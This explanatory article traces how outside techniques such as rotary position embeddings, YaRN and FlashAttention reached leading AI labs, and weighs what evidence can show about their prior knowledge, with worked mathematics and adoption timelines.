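# Techniques from academia and smaller labs later adopted by frontier AI developers

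## What counts as an outside technique, and how can anyone tell what a leading lab already knew?

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, combine dozens of methods for representing text, arranging the computation and learning from human judgements. A handful of companies build the strongest models, but they did not invent every method they use. Universities, start-ups and companies with weaker models have published methods that the strongest models later used, or that many people believe they used. The best-known candidates are rotary position embeddings (a way to encode word order), FlashAttention (a faster way to run a model's central operation on a graphics chip), LoRA (a way to adapt a finished model with fewer resources), direct preference optimization (a simpler way to train on human choices), multi-head latent attention (a way to save memory) and GRPO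 (a reinforcement-learning algorithm).

How much the leading companies gained from such publications matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a new method. Publication mainly helps trailing developers if the leaders already have most useful ideas, but otherwise it speeds up the leaders too. The decision is hardest for safety research, because some of it also makes models more capable. A 2025 forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, lists the fear of giving competitors "a free capability boost" among the reasons a company might withhold such work. One of its hard cases is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed to make models behave better but which also made chatbots profitable. Researchers outside the companies face the same choice, but they have to guess what the companies already know.

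### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Nearly all current models follow the Transformer design, which Google researchers published in 2017. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. Part of each layer processes every token separately. The other part, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For the current token i and each token j up to and including i, it then computes:

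score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the division by √d stops the scores from growing with that length. The weights add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. In "The pump failed because it overheated", a large weight on "pump" brings information about the pump into the vector for "it". A layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

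These formulas don't depend on the order of the earlier tokens, so designers usually supply word order separately. The number of scores grows with n² for a text of n tokens, so long texts take a lot of computation.

While a model writes, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the program stores them in the KV cache and computes only those of the newest token. This saves a lot of arithmetic but the cache can take up a lot of memory. For example, in a hypothetical model with 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, vectors of 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes to the cache, or about 2.6 megabytes. A text of 100,000 tokens fills about 262 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte graphics chips can hold.

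Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers in its matrices) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning trains the pre-trained model further for a narrower purpose, for instance on examples of good answers to questions.

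Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a form of fine-tuning that needs no model answers, only choices. People see two answers, A and B, to the same prompt x and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model r, which gives each answer a score, such that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average of

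r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

In this expression, y is the answer, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. The second term penalizes the model for drifting away from that copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model tends to find odd answers that score well but read badly.

The usual algorithm for this step has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI published in 2017. For each token, PPO takes the ratio ρ between the token's probability now and its probability when the model wrote the answer. It also estimates an advantage A, the amount by which the result beat expectations, and maximises

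min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

with ε a small number such as 0.2. The clipping removes any gain from pushing a probability far in one update, which keeps training stable. The expectation comes from one more network, the value model, often about as large as the language model itself. A full RLHF run can thus involve four large networks at once: the model in training, its frozen copy, the reward model and the value model. Direct preference optimization and GRPO each do away with part of this machinery.

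### Terms

A *leading lab* is a developer whose best model was among the most capable at the date under discussion. An *outside technique* is a method that a university, a start-up or a company other than a leading lab published first. *Inflow* happens when a leading lab adopts an outside technique that it was not already using. *Prior use* means that a lab used the technique, or a close equivalent, before anyone published it. A *closed model* is one whose developer publishes neither its weights (the trained parameters) nor its training methods. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and whose architecture anyone can inspect.

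Deciding what counts as a "close equivalent" takes judgement. Two teams can save the same amount of memory with different formulas, and whether the second team's formula counts as new to the first depends on how much better it performs. "Published first" is easier to apply, but it determines only who gets the credit, not who had the idea first.

### Three states of knowledge

When an outside technique appears, a leading lab can be in one of three positions. It may be *unaware*, meaning nobody there has had the idea. The idea may be *idle*, meaning somebody at the lab has proposed it but the lab has neither tested nor used it. Or the technique may already be in *secret use*, meaning the lab uses it but has not disclosed that.

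In a hypothetical case, a university group publishes a method in March that halves the KV cache without reducing quality. In September, a leading lab releases a closed model that accepts texts twice as long as its predecessor did, at a lower price. An engineer at the lab may have first learned of the method from the paper and built it into the new model. Or a colleague may have described the same method two years earlier in an internal note that nobody had found time to test, and the university's results then persuaded the team to use it. Or the lab may have been using the method since the previous year, and the lower price came from newer chips. The public evidence is the same in all three cases, so an outsider has no reason to favour one over another, and cannot rule out that the lab never adopted the method.

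Only a disclosure can show whether a lab took a method from a published paper or was already using it, and not every disclosure does. Suppose the lab publishes a report that cites a university's paper for a method it uses. The citation proves that the lab knows the paper, but a lab that had used the method all along would also have cited it, because the paper gives the method a name that readers recognise. A sentence such as "we replaced our earlier cache with this method" would be much stronger evidence of adoption, since it rules out earlier secret use. An engineer's remark that "we had this running in 2024" would, if true, suggest that the lab already had the method.

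Publication leads to inflow whether a lab was unaware of an idea or had thought of it but not pursued it. The unaware lab gains both the idea and the evidence that it works, while the other gains only the evidence. That evidence may still be the harder part to produce, since an idea can be proposed in an afternoon but a convincing test can take a large amount of computing time. A lab can therefore truthfully say "We had thought of that" and still have gained months from the paper.

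### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table ranks the available evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own technical report | Use in a named model; inflow, if the report also says what the method replaced | Whether the idea had been idle at the lab |
| Open weights | Use of an architecture in a released model, or its absence from an older one | The training algorithm, and anything in unreleased models |
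| Product documentation | That the lab runs the method for its customers | Use in the lab's own best model |
| A named employee's statement | Any of the three states, if the statement is specific and dated | The employee's memory, and their interest in the answer |
| A leaked document | That somebody at the lab knew the idea by a certain date | Whether the lab acted on it |
| An analyst's unsourced claim | Nothing by itself | Everything, though it may lead to better evidence |

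A technical report ranks first because it can cover training as well as architecture, but its value depends on how detailed it is. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model that OpenAI pre-trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI withheld further details of the architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, so the report is almost useless for tracing the origin of GPT-4's less obvious ingredients.

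Open weights are more reliable evidence on a narrower range of questions, because anyone can check them without trusting the developer. The two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 are valuable for this reason. A series of open-weight models is better still, because if an older model lacks a method and its successor has it, the developer adopted the method between the two, at least in its released models. However, nobody can tell from the weights whether PPO or some other algorithm produced them, or which program computed the attention.

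Employees' statements vary greatly in how much they establish about a lab's methods. When GPT-4 came out, Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Fortune that the company had spent about six months fine-tuning the model after pre-training, partly with human feedback. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reports this and quotes Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, on how OpenAI had reduced the model's false statements: "We just teach it not to hallucinate." Both men were named and in a position to know, but only Lowe's account establishes the use of a method. Employees also have a reason to remember their own lab as early, since people dislike having missed a good idea. Their statements are still useful because they can describe failed tests and abandoned proposals, which seldom reach a technical report. A leaked document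 can provide some of the same evidence, as the Google memo that discusses LoRA does, but it may record only one engineer's opinion.

Dates need care with every kind of evidence. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that the models behind the major chatbots spend months inside the companies before release. A release date therefore gives only the latest time at which a lab could have adopted a method, and the lab may have adopted it much earlier. If a paper appears in March and a model that uses its method appears in May, there is a serious possibility that the lab was using the method before the paper came out. A gap of two years makes it more plausible that the lab took the method from outside, but does not prove it.

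No item in the table can firmly establish that a lab was unaware of a technique, because that would require showing that nobody among hundreds or thousands of staff had ever had the idea. Outsiders can usually show only that a lab was not using a method, which is enough for it to count as inflow.

### The record comes mostly from labs that publish

Most documented cases of adoption come from developers that describe their models, and these developers often do not have the best ones. This limits even the most systematic count of who invented what. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) took a list of innovations from a survey of language models, traced each to the publication that first introduced it, and checked which of them the ten largest publicly documented models had adopted by June 2023. Google's innovations were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's appeared about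 a third as often. Google, OpenAI and Meta together accounted for most of the innovations on the list.

The count is useful evidence that the big companies developed many of their own techniques, but it relies on what each model's paper discloses, so a paper like GPT-4's can add very little. Credit also goes to whoever published first, even if a leading lab had used the method privately for two years before a university published it.

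Meta published a good deal about its models, so its adoption of outside techniques is easier to trace than that of most large companies. Yet Cottier and colleagues found that it had "consistently trailed behind the frontier" in the size of its training runs, and put the smallest gap at sixfold, in May 2022. Training compute is not the same as capability, so this finding alone does not settle whether Meta was a leading lab at a given date. Still, a citation in a Meta paper may show only that a method reached a wealthy company whose training runs were smaller than those at the frontier. OpenAI or Google may already have had the method, or may never have wanted it.

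The imbalance persisted in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. One group of criteria covers a model's basic properties, its detailed architecture, the other models it derives from, and the computation it needs to run. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which release weights, met 75% of these criteria. Anthropic met 25%, and OpenAI, Google and xAI met none. Google and OpenAI had submitted their own reports to the index, so their zeros are not due to researchers overlooking a public document. Only five of the 13 companies described their architecture in detail.

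If a leading lab doesn't disclose whether a closed model uses a published method, the lab may have adopted the method from the paper without acknowledging it, or may have already been using it without claiming so. The lab's silence is not a reason to assume either.

### Leading labs publish less than they did

Google published the Transformer in an ordinary research paper. But in March 2023, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* cited the "competitive landscape" and safety as reasons for withholding details of the model. Sutskever told Kahn that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become a more important reason to limit such information as models grew more capable.

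In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the lab had introduced stricter vetting of papers to protect its edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. An excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the Financial Times report and its anonymous sources, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm it. If the account is right, DeepMind could already be using a method when an outside group publishes it during the embargo, and the outside group would look like its inventor.

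The wider trend in disclosure is harder to measure than the figures suggest. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had kept only nine of the 100 criteria unchanged and made several others stricter. Seven companies submitted reports, down from 14, and the set of companies changed too. The drop therefore reflects both a real change in behaviour and a harder test. Stanford HAI offers a steadier comparison. Among notable AI models of 2020, about as many came with open-source training code as without any. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 80 came without their training code and four had open-source code. Several of the most resource-intensive recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also lack published parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times. Code and parameter counts don't describe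 a lab's methods, but a lab that withholds them seldom explains its methods either.

None of this shows how much valuable research the labs are withholding. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, has said that most of its research on existential risk does get published. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes both, and they may both be right, since French-Owen was referring mainly to work on practical harms such as hate speech and prompt injection. The post also gives ordinary reasons for not publishing. Teams under pressure don't have time to write good papers, and engineering work that builds on known methods may not seem worth a paper. Unpublished ideas can also spread between labs, and the post cites a former OpenAI employee who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around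 informally". A leading lab could therefore have a close equivalent of an outside technique because a rival's engineer mentioned it, or because its own staff built it and thought it too minor to write up.

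## How did rotary position embeddings reach Google, Meta and OpenAI?

Attention is not affected by the order of earlier tokens, so a model has trouble telling "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog" unless its designers add information about position separately. Most open-weight models now do this with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. Five employees of Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen, published the method in April 2021. A year later, Google announced a 540-billion-parameter model that used it.

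### What the leading labs used before 2021

Google's 2017 Transformer used *sinusoidal* embeddings. For each position, a fixed formula gives a vector of sines and cosines, and the model adds this vector to the token's own. The formula covers any position and needs no training, but the addition mixes position with meaning. If x is a token's vector, p its position vector and W the product of the query and key matrices, the score between positions m and n (leaving out the division by √d) becomes

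(xₘ + pₘ)ᵀW(xₙ + pₙ) = xₘᵀWxₙ + xₘᵀWpₙ + pₘᵀWxₙ + pₘᵀWpₙ.

The first term compares only the two tokens' contents. The absolute positions m and n appear separately in the other terms, so the model has to learn from data that positions 5 and 3 are related in the same way as positions 105 and 103.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) used *learned absolute* embeddings, which replace the formula with one trained vector per position. This is simple, but a model with 2,048 trained vectors has none for position 2,049. *Rotary Embeddings*, a blog post by the volunteer research collective EleutherAI, points out that the vectors also lack a consistent meaning. Developers pack short texts together into one training sequence and split long texts across several, so position 700 may be the start of one document and the middle of another.

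*Relative* embeddings encode the distance between two tokens. A 2018 method from Google trained a vector for each distance but treated all distances beyond a limit as equal, which loses information about distant tokens. Google's T5 model, from 2019, instead added a trained number to each attention score according to the distance. This requires the full table of scores between all pairs of positions, so it is incompatible with several substitutes for attention that save computation by not building that table.

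### How the rotation works

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, started from the property they wanted. The score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n should depend on the contents of the two vectors and on the distance m − n, and on nothing else:

f(q, m) · f(k, n) = g(q, k, m − n).

The task is to find the function f. Suppose first that q and k have only two numbers each, so that each is an arrow in a plane with a length and a direction. If both tokens stand at the same position, the distance is zero, and the score has to be the same as if both stood at position 0, where f leaves the arrows alone. The simplest way to ensure this is for f never to change an arrow's length. The directions can change, but the difference between the angle added at m and the angle added at n may depend only on m − n. Each step to the next position must therefore add the same angle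 θ, and position m adds mθ. So f is a rotation:

f(q, m) = (q₁ cos mθ − q₂ sin mθ, q₁ sin mθ + q₂ cos mθ).

After the rotation, the score is |q||k| cos(a + (m − n)θ), where a is the original angle from the key to the query.

If the query and the key are both (1, 0) and θ is 1 radian, the query at position 5 becomes (cos 5, sin 5), or about (0.284, −0.959), and the key at position 3 becomes (cos 3, sin 3), or about (−0.990, 0.141). Their dot product is about −0.281 − 0.135 = −0.416, which is cos 2. If both tokens move 100 places along, the query at position 105 is about (−0.241, −0.971) and the key at position 103 is about (−0.782, 0.623). Their dot product is still about −0.416.

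One pair of numbers is not enough, because rotations repeat. Seven full turns come to almost exactly 44 radians, so in this example a distance of 46 gives nearly the same score as a distance of 2. Real queries and keys have many more numbers. Su and colleagues split a vector of length d into d/2 pairs and gave each pair its own speed:

θᵢ = 10000^(−2(i−1)/d), for i = 1, …, d/2.

A head with 128 numbers has 64 pairs. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Somewhat like the hands of a clock, the fast pairs distinguish neighbouring words and the slow ones distinguish distant parts of the text.

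The method adds no trained parameters and doesn't change the values. A key's rotation depends only on its own position, so a program can rotate each key once and keep it in the KV cache. Su and colleagues showed that with these rotation speeds, the scores tend to shrink as the distance grows. This suits language because distant words usually matter less. Because the method acts on queries and keys separately, it doesn't need T5's full table and works with the substitutes for attention that take less compute.

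### How good was the evidence in 2021?

The first version of the paper, dated 20 April 2021, contained only preliminary experiments in Chinese. Su and colleagues replaced the absolute position embeddings in WoBERT, an existing Chinese model, with rotary ones and pre-trained the new model on about 34 gigabytes of text. They tested it on descriptions of court cases, where the task was to decide which of two cases was more similar to a third. With texts cut off at 512 tokens, their model got 68.29% of the 1,536 test cases right and WoBERT got 68.10%. With the limit raised to 1,024, their model got 69.79%, about 26 more cases than WoBERT got right at 512. They gave no figure for WoBERT at 1,024, so the gain may come from the longer texts rather than from better handling of word order.

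A revision in October 2021 added English experiments, with mixed results. On English-to-German translation, the rotary model scored 27.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 27.3 for the original Transformer. On six language-understanding tasks, it beat Google's BERT model on three and lost on three. It scored 86.4 on recognising duplicate questions against BERT's 71.2, but this gap is so much larger than the others that the two scores may not be comparable. Its largest loss was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 80.2 against BERT's 84.6. Su and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain why their model learned faster than others or why it did better on long texts. A leading lab that read only this paper would have had little reason to change its design.

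EleutherAI produced much better evidence. Its members had read Su's Chinese blog posts from earlier that year, and they published their own post on 20 April 2021, the day the paper's first version appeared. They compared rotary embeddings with the two methods that mattered most to the leading labs, GPT-3's learned absolute embeddings and T5's relative ones. The table gives the final loss on held-out text, where a lower loss means better predictions.

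| Model size and training data | Learned absolute | T5 relative | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, about 30 billion tokens | 2.809 | 2.801 | 2.759 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, about 8 billion tokens | 2.240 | 2.223 | 2.173 |

EleutherAI reported that, at the larger size, training with rotary embeddings converged about 30% faster than with learned absolute embeddings and 10–20% faster than with T5's method. The rotations added only 1–3% to the running time once the team had optimised the code.

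These comparisons changed only the position method, and the result was the same in two codebases and on two datasets. However, the log of the larger experiment, EleutherAI's *Position encoding shootout*, lists only one run for each of the three methods, so nobody could see how much the results varied by chance. Eight billion tokens is also a short run (Google later trained its rotary model on 780 billion), and a method that learns faster at the start may not end up ahead. Still, repeating a test at this scale takes little compute, and the change takes a few dozen lines of code, so EleutherAI's results gave any lab a good reason to run the test itself.

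The post also brought the method to people who did not read Chinese. *Gradient Update #1*, a newsletter from The Gradient for machine-learning practitioners, discussed rotary embeddings using EleutherAI's explanation. One of its commentators, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, wrote that "the method really works well".

### Who adopted it, and when

EleutherAI was the first to use the method in a large English-language model. By the time of its post, it had added rotary embeddings to four codebases. Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used one of these, Mesh Transformer JAX, to train GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model released in June 2021. EleutherAI's larger 2022 model, described in *GPT NeoX 20B*, also used the method.

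Google followed with PaLM, its largest language model, in April 2022. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of published designs, lists rotary embeddings among the changes that Google made to the usual architecture. It also lists "parallel layers", which compute the two parts of each layer side by side instead of one after the other. EleutherAI's NeoX team credited that arrangement to Wang's 2021 work. PaLM shares these two uncommon features with GPT-J, which came out ten months earlier. Google's engineers had probably studied EleutherAI's work, though they could have arrived at both features on their own.

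The weights show that Meta used learned absolute position embeddings in its OPT models of May 2022 and rotary ones in its LLaMA models of February 2023. The LLaMA paper credits the method to Su and colleagues and names EleutherAI's GPT-Neo as the inspiration for using it. This is the clearest documented case of the method passing from the Shenzhen group to a large American company, though Meta's training runs were smaller than those at the frontier.

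OpenAI disclosed its use of rotary position embeddings much later, in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card describes two open-weight models that build on GPT-2 and GPT-3 but replace their learned absolute position embeddings with rotary ones, and it includes a citation for the method. OpenAI therefore changed its method between 2020 and 2025, at least in the models it has described.

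| Model | Developer | Public since | Months after *RoFormer* | Earlier method at the same developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 2 | Learned absolute (GPT-Neo, 2021) |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 12 | Relative (T5, 2019) |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | 22 | Learned absolute (OPT, 2022) |
| Gemma | Google | February 2024 | 34 | Rotary (PaLM, 2022) |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | 52 | Learned absolute (GPT-3, 2020) |

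The lags in the table are upper limits. Google had to settle PaLM's design before training it, so it adopted the method in well under 12 months. Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, doesn't count as a new adoption, but outsiders can confirm from its weights that Google kept using the method. Google says it built Gemma from the same research and technology as Gemini, its main closed model, so Gemini probably uses rotary embeddings, or did when Gemma was built.

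The figure of 52 months for OpenAI is a poor guide to when the company made the change. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders don't know how that model encodes position. Ryan Lowe said its fine-tuning took six months, which puts the end of pre-training around September 2022, more than a year after EleutherAI's post and some months after PaLM. OpenAI therefore had time to adopt the method for GPT-4, and it had good reason to try it. Anthropic does not publish Claude's architecture either, and it has no related open-weight model from which to guess.

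### YaRN, a second import

Rotary embeddings also have a weakness, and people outside the leading labs did much of the work of fixing it. A model trained on texts of 4,096 tokens usually fails on much longer ones. The scores depend only on the distance between words, but longer texts contain greater distances. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) traced part of the trouble to the slow pairs. With the speeds given above and 128 numbers per head, 18 of the 64 pairs need more than 4,096 tokens to complete one turn. Training therefore covers only some of their angles, and longer texts produce new ones.

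Researchers at Meta and a pseudonymous developer, kaiokendev, had both proposed, at about the same time in 2023, stretching a model's context from length L to length L′ by dividing every position by s = L′/L and fine-tuning briefly. With s = 32, position 131,072 gets the angles that position 4,096 had before. But the division also slows the fast pairs. Neighbouring tokens that were 1 radian apart in the fastest pair end up 1/32 of a radian apart, which makes their order hard for the model to distinguish. Peng and colleagues reported that the output of models stretched in this way began to degrade beyond about s = 8, even after fine-tuning.

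YaRN treats the pairs differently according to r, the number of full turns a pair makes within the original length L. For Meta's LLaMA models, Peng and colleagues recommended these rules:

- If r is above 32, keep the speed θ, because the pair only helps to order nearby tokens.
- If r is below 1, use θ/s, so that the pair never reaches an unfamiliar angle.
- In between, use (1 − γ)θ/s + γθ, with γ = (r − 1)/31.

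YaRN also multiplies every score by (0.1 ln s + 1)², which makes attention more selective. For s = 32 the factor is about 1.81. Peng and colleagues found this formula by fitting it to LLaMA models of four sizes, not by deriving it from theory. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models for 400 steps to extend the context window 16-fold, then for another 200 steps to reach 32-fold. The final models could use 128,000 tokens, although the fine-tuning texts were only 64,000 tokens long. In total, the fine-tuning used less than about 0.1% as much data as the original pre-training.

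A team from Nous Research (a start-up), EleutherAI and the University of Geneva developed YaRN. Some of the ideas had first appeared in pseudonymous online posts, including one on Reddit. About 23 months after the paper, OpenAI used YaRN in gpt-oss to extend the half of the layers that attend to the whole text to 131,072 tokens. The other half attend only to nearby tokens.

OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that could handle long texts before YaRN was published. OpenAI offered a version of GPT-4 that could handle about 32,000 tokens in March 2023, and Anthropic offered a Claude model that could handle 100,000 that May. The companies may have trained on long texts directly or used their own stretching methods. OpenAI may have chosen YaRN for gpt-oss partly because public software for running open-weight models already supported it.

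Meta's Code Llama, from August 2023, is similarly hard to classify. Meta raised the constant 10,000 in the speed formula to 1,000,000, which slows the slow pairs much more than the fast ones. Peng and colleagues recognised this as a version of a method that one of the pseudonymous posts had described earlier that year, but Meta called it "adjusted base frequency". The change is simple enough that two groups could easily have found it separately.

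### Later changes to the method

Some recent models keep the rotation but change how they apply it. In Gemma 3 (March 2025), Google raised the constant to 1,000,000 in the layers that attend to the whole text and kept it at 10,000 in those that attend only to nearby tokens. In Llama 4 (April 2025), Meta left position embeddings out of some layers. This can work because a model that attends only to earlier tokens picks up part of the token order without position embeddings. DeepSeek's latent attention needs a separate rotary key because its compressed cache does not combine well with the rotation.

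All of these models still use rotary embeddings at least in part, and researchers were still building on the method in 2026. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, called it "a core component of modern Transformer architectures" and rewrote it as matrix multiplications that give identical results but run faster on some chips. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) generalises the rotation. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the fast and slow pairs differently during fine-tuning.

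### Did a leading lab have the idea first?

Google came close to rotary embeddings in 2017. Its sinusoidal embeddings use the same sines and cosines, with the same constant of 10,000, and the vector for position m + k is a rotated copy of the vector for position m. "Attention Is All You Need" gives the simple form of a fixed shift in position as one reason for choosing sines. But the original Transformer added the position vector to the token's vector, whereas Su and colleagues rotated the query and the key. The change looks so small that many people at EleutherAI first asked how the new method differed from the sinusoidal one. Somebody at Google may well have thought of it and not tested it.

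The closest published forerunner also came from outside the leading labs. Benyou Wang and other academics had used complex numbers to represent word order in a 2020 paper that Su and colleagues cited. Multiplying a number by a complex number of length one rotates it in the plane.

There is no public sign that a leading lab used rotary embeddings before April 2021, and the labs' own models are evidence against it. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with learned absolute embeddings, which converged the slowest of the three methods in EleutherAI's larger test. It probably would not have done so if it had already known of a better method that added almost no computation. OpenAI could still have discovered rotary embeddings privately in the year or so after GPT-3. Google most plausibly adopted them from outside, given the dates and the features shared with GPT-J, whether the idea was new to Google or already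 known there but unused.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker because the company disclosed so little between 2020 and 2025, but it had many ways to hear of the method. Leo Gao, one of the eight people who wrote EleutherAI's post, later became a researcher at OpenAI.

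## Was FlashAttention new to the leading labs?

FlashAttention gives the same results as ordinary attention and changes only how a graphics chip produces them. Unlike rotary embeddings, it doesn't change what a model computes, so a lab doesn't have to train models to learn whether it helps. Tri Dao and four colleagues, at Stanford University and the University at Buffalo, released it in May 2022. It made training faster and removed the largest use of memory in processing long texts. Two Google researchers had published a way to remove that memory use five months earlier, so at least one leading lab already had part of the idea.

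### Why standard attention is slow

A standard attention program builds a table with a score for every pair of tokens. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each head's table has about 67 million entries (8,192 × 8,192), which take up 134 megabytes at two bytes each. The head's queries, keys, values and outputs take up only about 8 megabytes in total if each vector has 128 numbers. In a layer with 64 heads, the tables take up 8.6 gigabytes.

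The A100, NVIDIA's main chip for training models in 2022, has 40 or 80 gigabytes of main memory, which its processors can read at 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. It also has about 20 megabytes of memory next to the processors, which is roughly ten times faster. The table is too big for the fast memory, so a standard program works in three steps:

1. It multiplies the queries by the keys and writes the scores to main memory.
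2. It reads the scores back, turns them into weights and writes the weights to main memory.
3. It reads the weights back and uses them to average the values.

The second step is the softmax, which takes exponentials and divides each by their sum. The program moves 134 megabytes four times, which takes about 0.36 milliseconds at 1.5 terabytes per second. At the A100's top speed, the multiplications would take only about 0.11 milliseconds, so the processors spend most of the time waiting for data.

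Many researchers had tried to speed up attention by skipping or approximating some of the scores. Dao, Fu and colleagues pointed out in *FlashAttention* (2022) that many of these methods reduced the arithmetic without saving any time, because they did not account for the time spent moving data to and from main memory. Their own method does slightly more arithmetic than standard attention but never writes the table of scores to main memory.

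### How FlashAttention avoids the table

FlashAttention splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit in the fast memory, a technique called tiling. It computes the scores for one block of queries and one block of keys, uses them immediately and then discards them.

The softmax makes this difficult because it needs the sum over a whole row of the table and the row's largest score, but the program has only one block of the row at a time. Programs subtract the largest score from every score in the row before taking exponentials, because the exponential of a score above about 89 is too large for the usual number formats. The subtraction doesn't change the weights.

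FlashAttention therefore keeps three running results for each query: the largest score so far, m, the sum of the exponentials so far, ℓ, and the output so far, o. It starts with m = −∞, ℓ = 0 and o = 0. For each new block, with scores sⱼ and values vⱼ, it computes

m′ = max(m, maxⱼ sⱼ)

ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′)

o′ = [e^(m − m′) ℓ o + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ − m′) vⱼ] / ℓ′.

The factor e^(m − m′) corrects the earlier sums whenever a new block contains a larger score.

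Suppose a query has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 3 with four tokens whose values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the program takes two tokens at a time. The largest score in the first block is 2, so the exponentials are e^(−1) ≈ 0.368 and e^0 = 1. Their sum is ℓ ≈ 1.368, and the output is o ≈ (3.68 + 20) / 1.368 ≈ 17.31.

The second block raises the largest score to 4. The correction factor is e^(−2) ≈ 0.135, which shrinks the old sum to about 0.185. The new exponentials are 1 and 0.368, so the new sum ℓ′ is about 1.553. The output becomes (0.185 × 17.31 + 30 + 14.72) / 1.553 ≈ 30.86. An ordinary softmax over all four scores gives weights of about 0.032, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.237, which produce the same weighted average of the values, 30.86.

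Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this needs the weights again. A standard program keeps them in main memory. For the hypothetical model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, they would take about 690 gigabytes for one text of 8,192 tokens. FlashAttention keeps only m and ℓ for each query and recomputes the weights, block by block, from

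Pᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / ℓᵢ.

The backward pass also uses a sum over each row. If gᵢ is the gradient for output oᵢ, the gradient for score sᵢⱼ is Pᵢⱼ(gᵢ · vⱼ − Dᵢ), where Dᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(gᵢ · vⱼ). Moving the sum inside the dot product gives Dᵢ = gᵢ · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼvⱼ = gᵢ · oᵢ, so the program can compute Dᵢ from two short vectors it already has, without needing the whole row at once.

Dao and colleagues measured the effect on attention in GPT-2 medium, one of the smaller versions of OpenAI's 2019 model. Recomputation raised the number of arithmetic operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

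The FlashAttention paper proved that its method's traffic between slow and fast memory grows in proportion to N²d²/M, for N tokens, vectors of d numbers and a fast memory that holds M numbers, while standard attention's traffic grows with N². With d = 64 and M around 50,000, d²/M is about one twelfth, close to the ninefold drop measured in the paper. No exact method can improve on this growth rate for every size of fast memory, though a better program can still gain a constant factor on a given chip.

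### Why adoption carries so little risk

Dao and colleagues proved that FlashAttention's output is mathematically identical to that of standard attention, so adopting it poses no risk to a model's quality apart from rounding. The two programs add numbers in a different order, so their last digits can differ. Rounding can matter when a developer trains with low-precision number formats, and *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) uses FlashAttention as its case study of training failures in these formats.

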